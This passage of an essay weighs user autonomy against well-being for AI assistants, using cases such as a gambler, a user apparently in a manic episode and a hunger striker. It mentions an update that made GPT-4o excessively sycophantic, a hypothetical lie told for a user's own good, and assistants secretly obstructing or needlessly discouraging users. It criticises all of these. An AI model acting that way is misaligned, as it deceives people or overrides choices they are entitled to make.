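On Sunday, the assistant could offer the gambler a rule that any change of mind takes effect only after three days. If he accepts, the assistant can hold him to it on Thursday without paternalism, because he chose the restriction. Freezing his bank account would still be wrong, because he never asked for that. An assistant with no record of Sunday's conversation may be unable to distinguish him from a man who saves up for one big bet a year and enjoys it.

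A user who appears to be in a manic episode writes at two in the morning that she hasn't slept for four nights, has never felt better and is about to buy a chain of hotels. She wants the assistant to email her resignation to her employer immediately. Needing little sleep, making grand plans and acting hastily are common signs of mania, and people in that state often don't recognize that anything is wrong. But the assistant can't diagnose her from a few messages, and she may have a new job and be joking about the rest.

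The assistant doesn't need a diagnosis to see that waiting does little harm. She can still resign in the morning if she means it, whereas her employer may not let her take back a resignation she didn't mean. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended interfering with a dangerous choice for long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. The assistant can interfere less than that, because it only has to decline to send the email tonight and tell her why. It should also ask whether this has happened before and whom she trusts, urge her to speak to a doctor that day, and avoid praising the hotel plan.

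If she answers that she signed a contract with another employer in March, most of the reason for waiting disappears. Writing secretly to her manager would be obstruction, and if the assistant was wrong about her, she could lose the job she was still entitled to.

### Where the positions agree

| Case | Agency position | Well-being position | Combined position | Role position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
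| Aid worker | Help her prepare | Help her prepare, and urge her not to go | Help her prepare, with insurance and a way to leave early | A travel planner helps; a health adviser also discusses the danger |
| Student | Explain the effect on the thesis, then write the plan | Press for more sleep and an extension | Write the plan, with an extension as a way out | A tutor discusses the work and won't write it for her |
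| Hunger striker | Give safety information, and help with his public statement | Give safety information, and urge him to stop | Give safety information, and explain how to stop safely | A health adviser gives safety information; a general tool also edits the statement |
| Gambler | Refuse the bet, as he asked on Sunday | Refuse the bet | Refuse the bet, and mention self-exclusion | A budgeting tool refuses; a betting site's assistant accepts unless a minimum standard stops it |
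| Apparent mania | Don't send the email tonight, but follow her decision once it is clear | Don't send it, and urge her to see a doctor | Save a draft for the morning | An email tool asks her to wait; a health adviser urges her to see a doctor |

On all four positions, the assistant should help the aid worker prepare, tell the student what short nights may do to her thesis, and give the hunger striker safety information. It should also refuse the bet and hold back the resignation on all four, as long as the role position includes a minimum standard. Without Sunday's instruction, the positions would disagree about the bet, because the agency position would allow an adult to lose his own £500.

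None of the positions supports deceiving the user. Someone who judged each answer only by its effect on well-being might defend an occasional lie, such as getting Owen to go to bed by telling him that the last miners had died. But the well-being position depends on users' trust, and people who learn that an assistant lies to them for their own good will stop telling it about their problems.

The disagreements are mostly about how hard to press people and what to do when they insist. The combined position is the best default because in most of these cases it gives people something useful without taking a decision away from them. When a person can't both pursue the project and keep her well-being freedom, the assistant should follow her choice, provided she has considered the goal and understands what she would give up. If there is serious doubt about either, the assistant should delay rather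 than refuse when possible.

### How little a conversation shows

A friend who had known Owen for twenty years could tell whether this was his usual enthusiasm or the start of a breakdown, but the assistant has only a few paragraphs of text to go on. A critic may conclude that it shouldn't comment on his life, or that it shouldn't help anyone do something risky when it knows so little.

The two conclusions can't both be right, and the assistant's ignorance doesn't justify either. That ignorance does make reversible steps more valuable, along with questions like the one about Owen's date. A plan with a review after two weeks gives Owen a chance to correct the assistant's mistakes. The assistant's ignorance is also a reason to leave considered decisions to Owen, because he knows what the assistant doesn't.

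A memory of earlier conversations would help, as it does with the gambler, but it also has dangers. In an example from the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation shows that he has a severe peanut allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy would ignore the danger, and adding a note about it without asking him would give the restaurant private information, so OpenAI wants the model to ask first. An assistant that remembered the resigning woman's stay in hospital should be equally careful. It could ask whether tonight feels similar, but it shouldn't treat every later career change as a symptom.

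### One policy for millions of users

An assistant gives similar advice to everyone who asks a similar question, so its mistakes add up in one direction, while a friend's bad advice harms one person. If 50,000 people a year asked about dangerous aid postings, and the assistant's discouraging tone put off one in fifty, war zones would have 1,000 fewer aid workers without anyone having decided that there should be fewer.

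A single model update can also change the advice for everyone at once, whereas a flattering friend might encourage only one person to buy a chain of hotels. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged this.

Mania shows why a policy needs different responses for different strengths of evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people ask an assistant to send a resignation at night, and 1% of them are in a manic episode. The warning signs appear in 80% of those people's messages and in 2% of everyone else's.

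| | In an episode | Not in an episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with warning signs | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Messages without them | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 278 people with warning signs, or 29%, are in an episode. If the assistant permanently refused to help these 278 people resign, it would be wrong about most of them. If it asked them to wait until morning, 198 people would lose a few hours and 80 might keep their jobs. It would still miss 20 people who are in an episode, which is a reason for employers to be understanding about resignations sent at night, but not for the assistant to delay all 10,000 people.

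Anthropic suggests a similar exercise in its constitution, in which Claude imagines the range of people who might plausibly send a given message and looks for the best response to all of them. But when the aid worker mentions her two earlier postings, she narrows that range, and the assistant can answer the smaller group differently.

An assistant can't avoid having a policy on welfare, as some critics would prefer, because doing whatever each user asks is also a policy. Under that policy, the assistant would have sent all 100 resignations from people in an episode. The scale of the system is a good reason to intervene mildly, let users change the defaults and check what happens to them afterwards. It also strengthens the case against obstruction, since one developer's mistaken idea of a good life could interfere with many people's plans.

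### Care and freedom as excuses

A company may refuse a request because it fears a lawsuit, but tell the user that it is concerned for his well-being. It may also do nothing for a user in trouble because intervening would cost money, and call this respect for his autonomy. The words "well-being" and "autonomy" are easy to misuse, and people outside the company can rarely see its motives.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. Protecting the company can conflict with the user's interests in the hunger striker's case. Refusing to discuss fasting might look safer to a lawyer, but it would be more dangerous for the striker.

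Claims about freedom deserve the same suspicion. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI write that AI "should maximize human empowerment", and they credit commercial competition with giving people choice. Empowerment here is close to agency freedom, and they may well mean it. But a company that sells AI benefits when people use more of it, so it has a reason to describe heavy use as empowerment. A student who uses an assistant every night may be finishing her thesis with it, or may no longer be able to write a page alone.

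One can test such claims without guessing at motives. A developer that cites well-being should be able to say what it is protecting, such as the striker's nerves, and why its answer does so better than a warning would. A developer that cites autonomy should be able to show that users knew about the alternatives and could stop when they wanted to. It should also apply the principle when doing so costs it money. A company's respect for autonomy is more credible if it lets people set binding limits on their own late-night use than if it only lets them use the product more.

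The Lawfare article raises a different suspicion, that Anthropic's values are those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and centre on the autonomous rational individual. An assistant built on that ideal might urge a young man to follow his own dreams when he wants his parents to have a say in his career. Sen's idea of agency allows for his choice, since a person can decide, after thinking about it, to give his family's wishes great weight. The assistant would fail to respect his agency if it treated his deference as a problem to solve. It should still notice if he writes that he has no choice, because his parents may then be making a decision he never agreed to leave to them.
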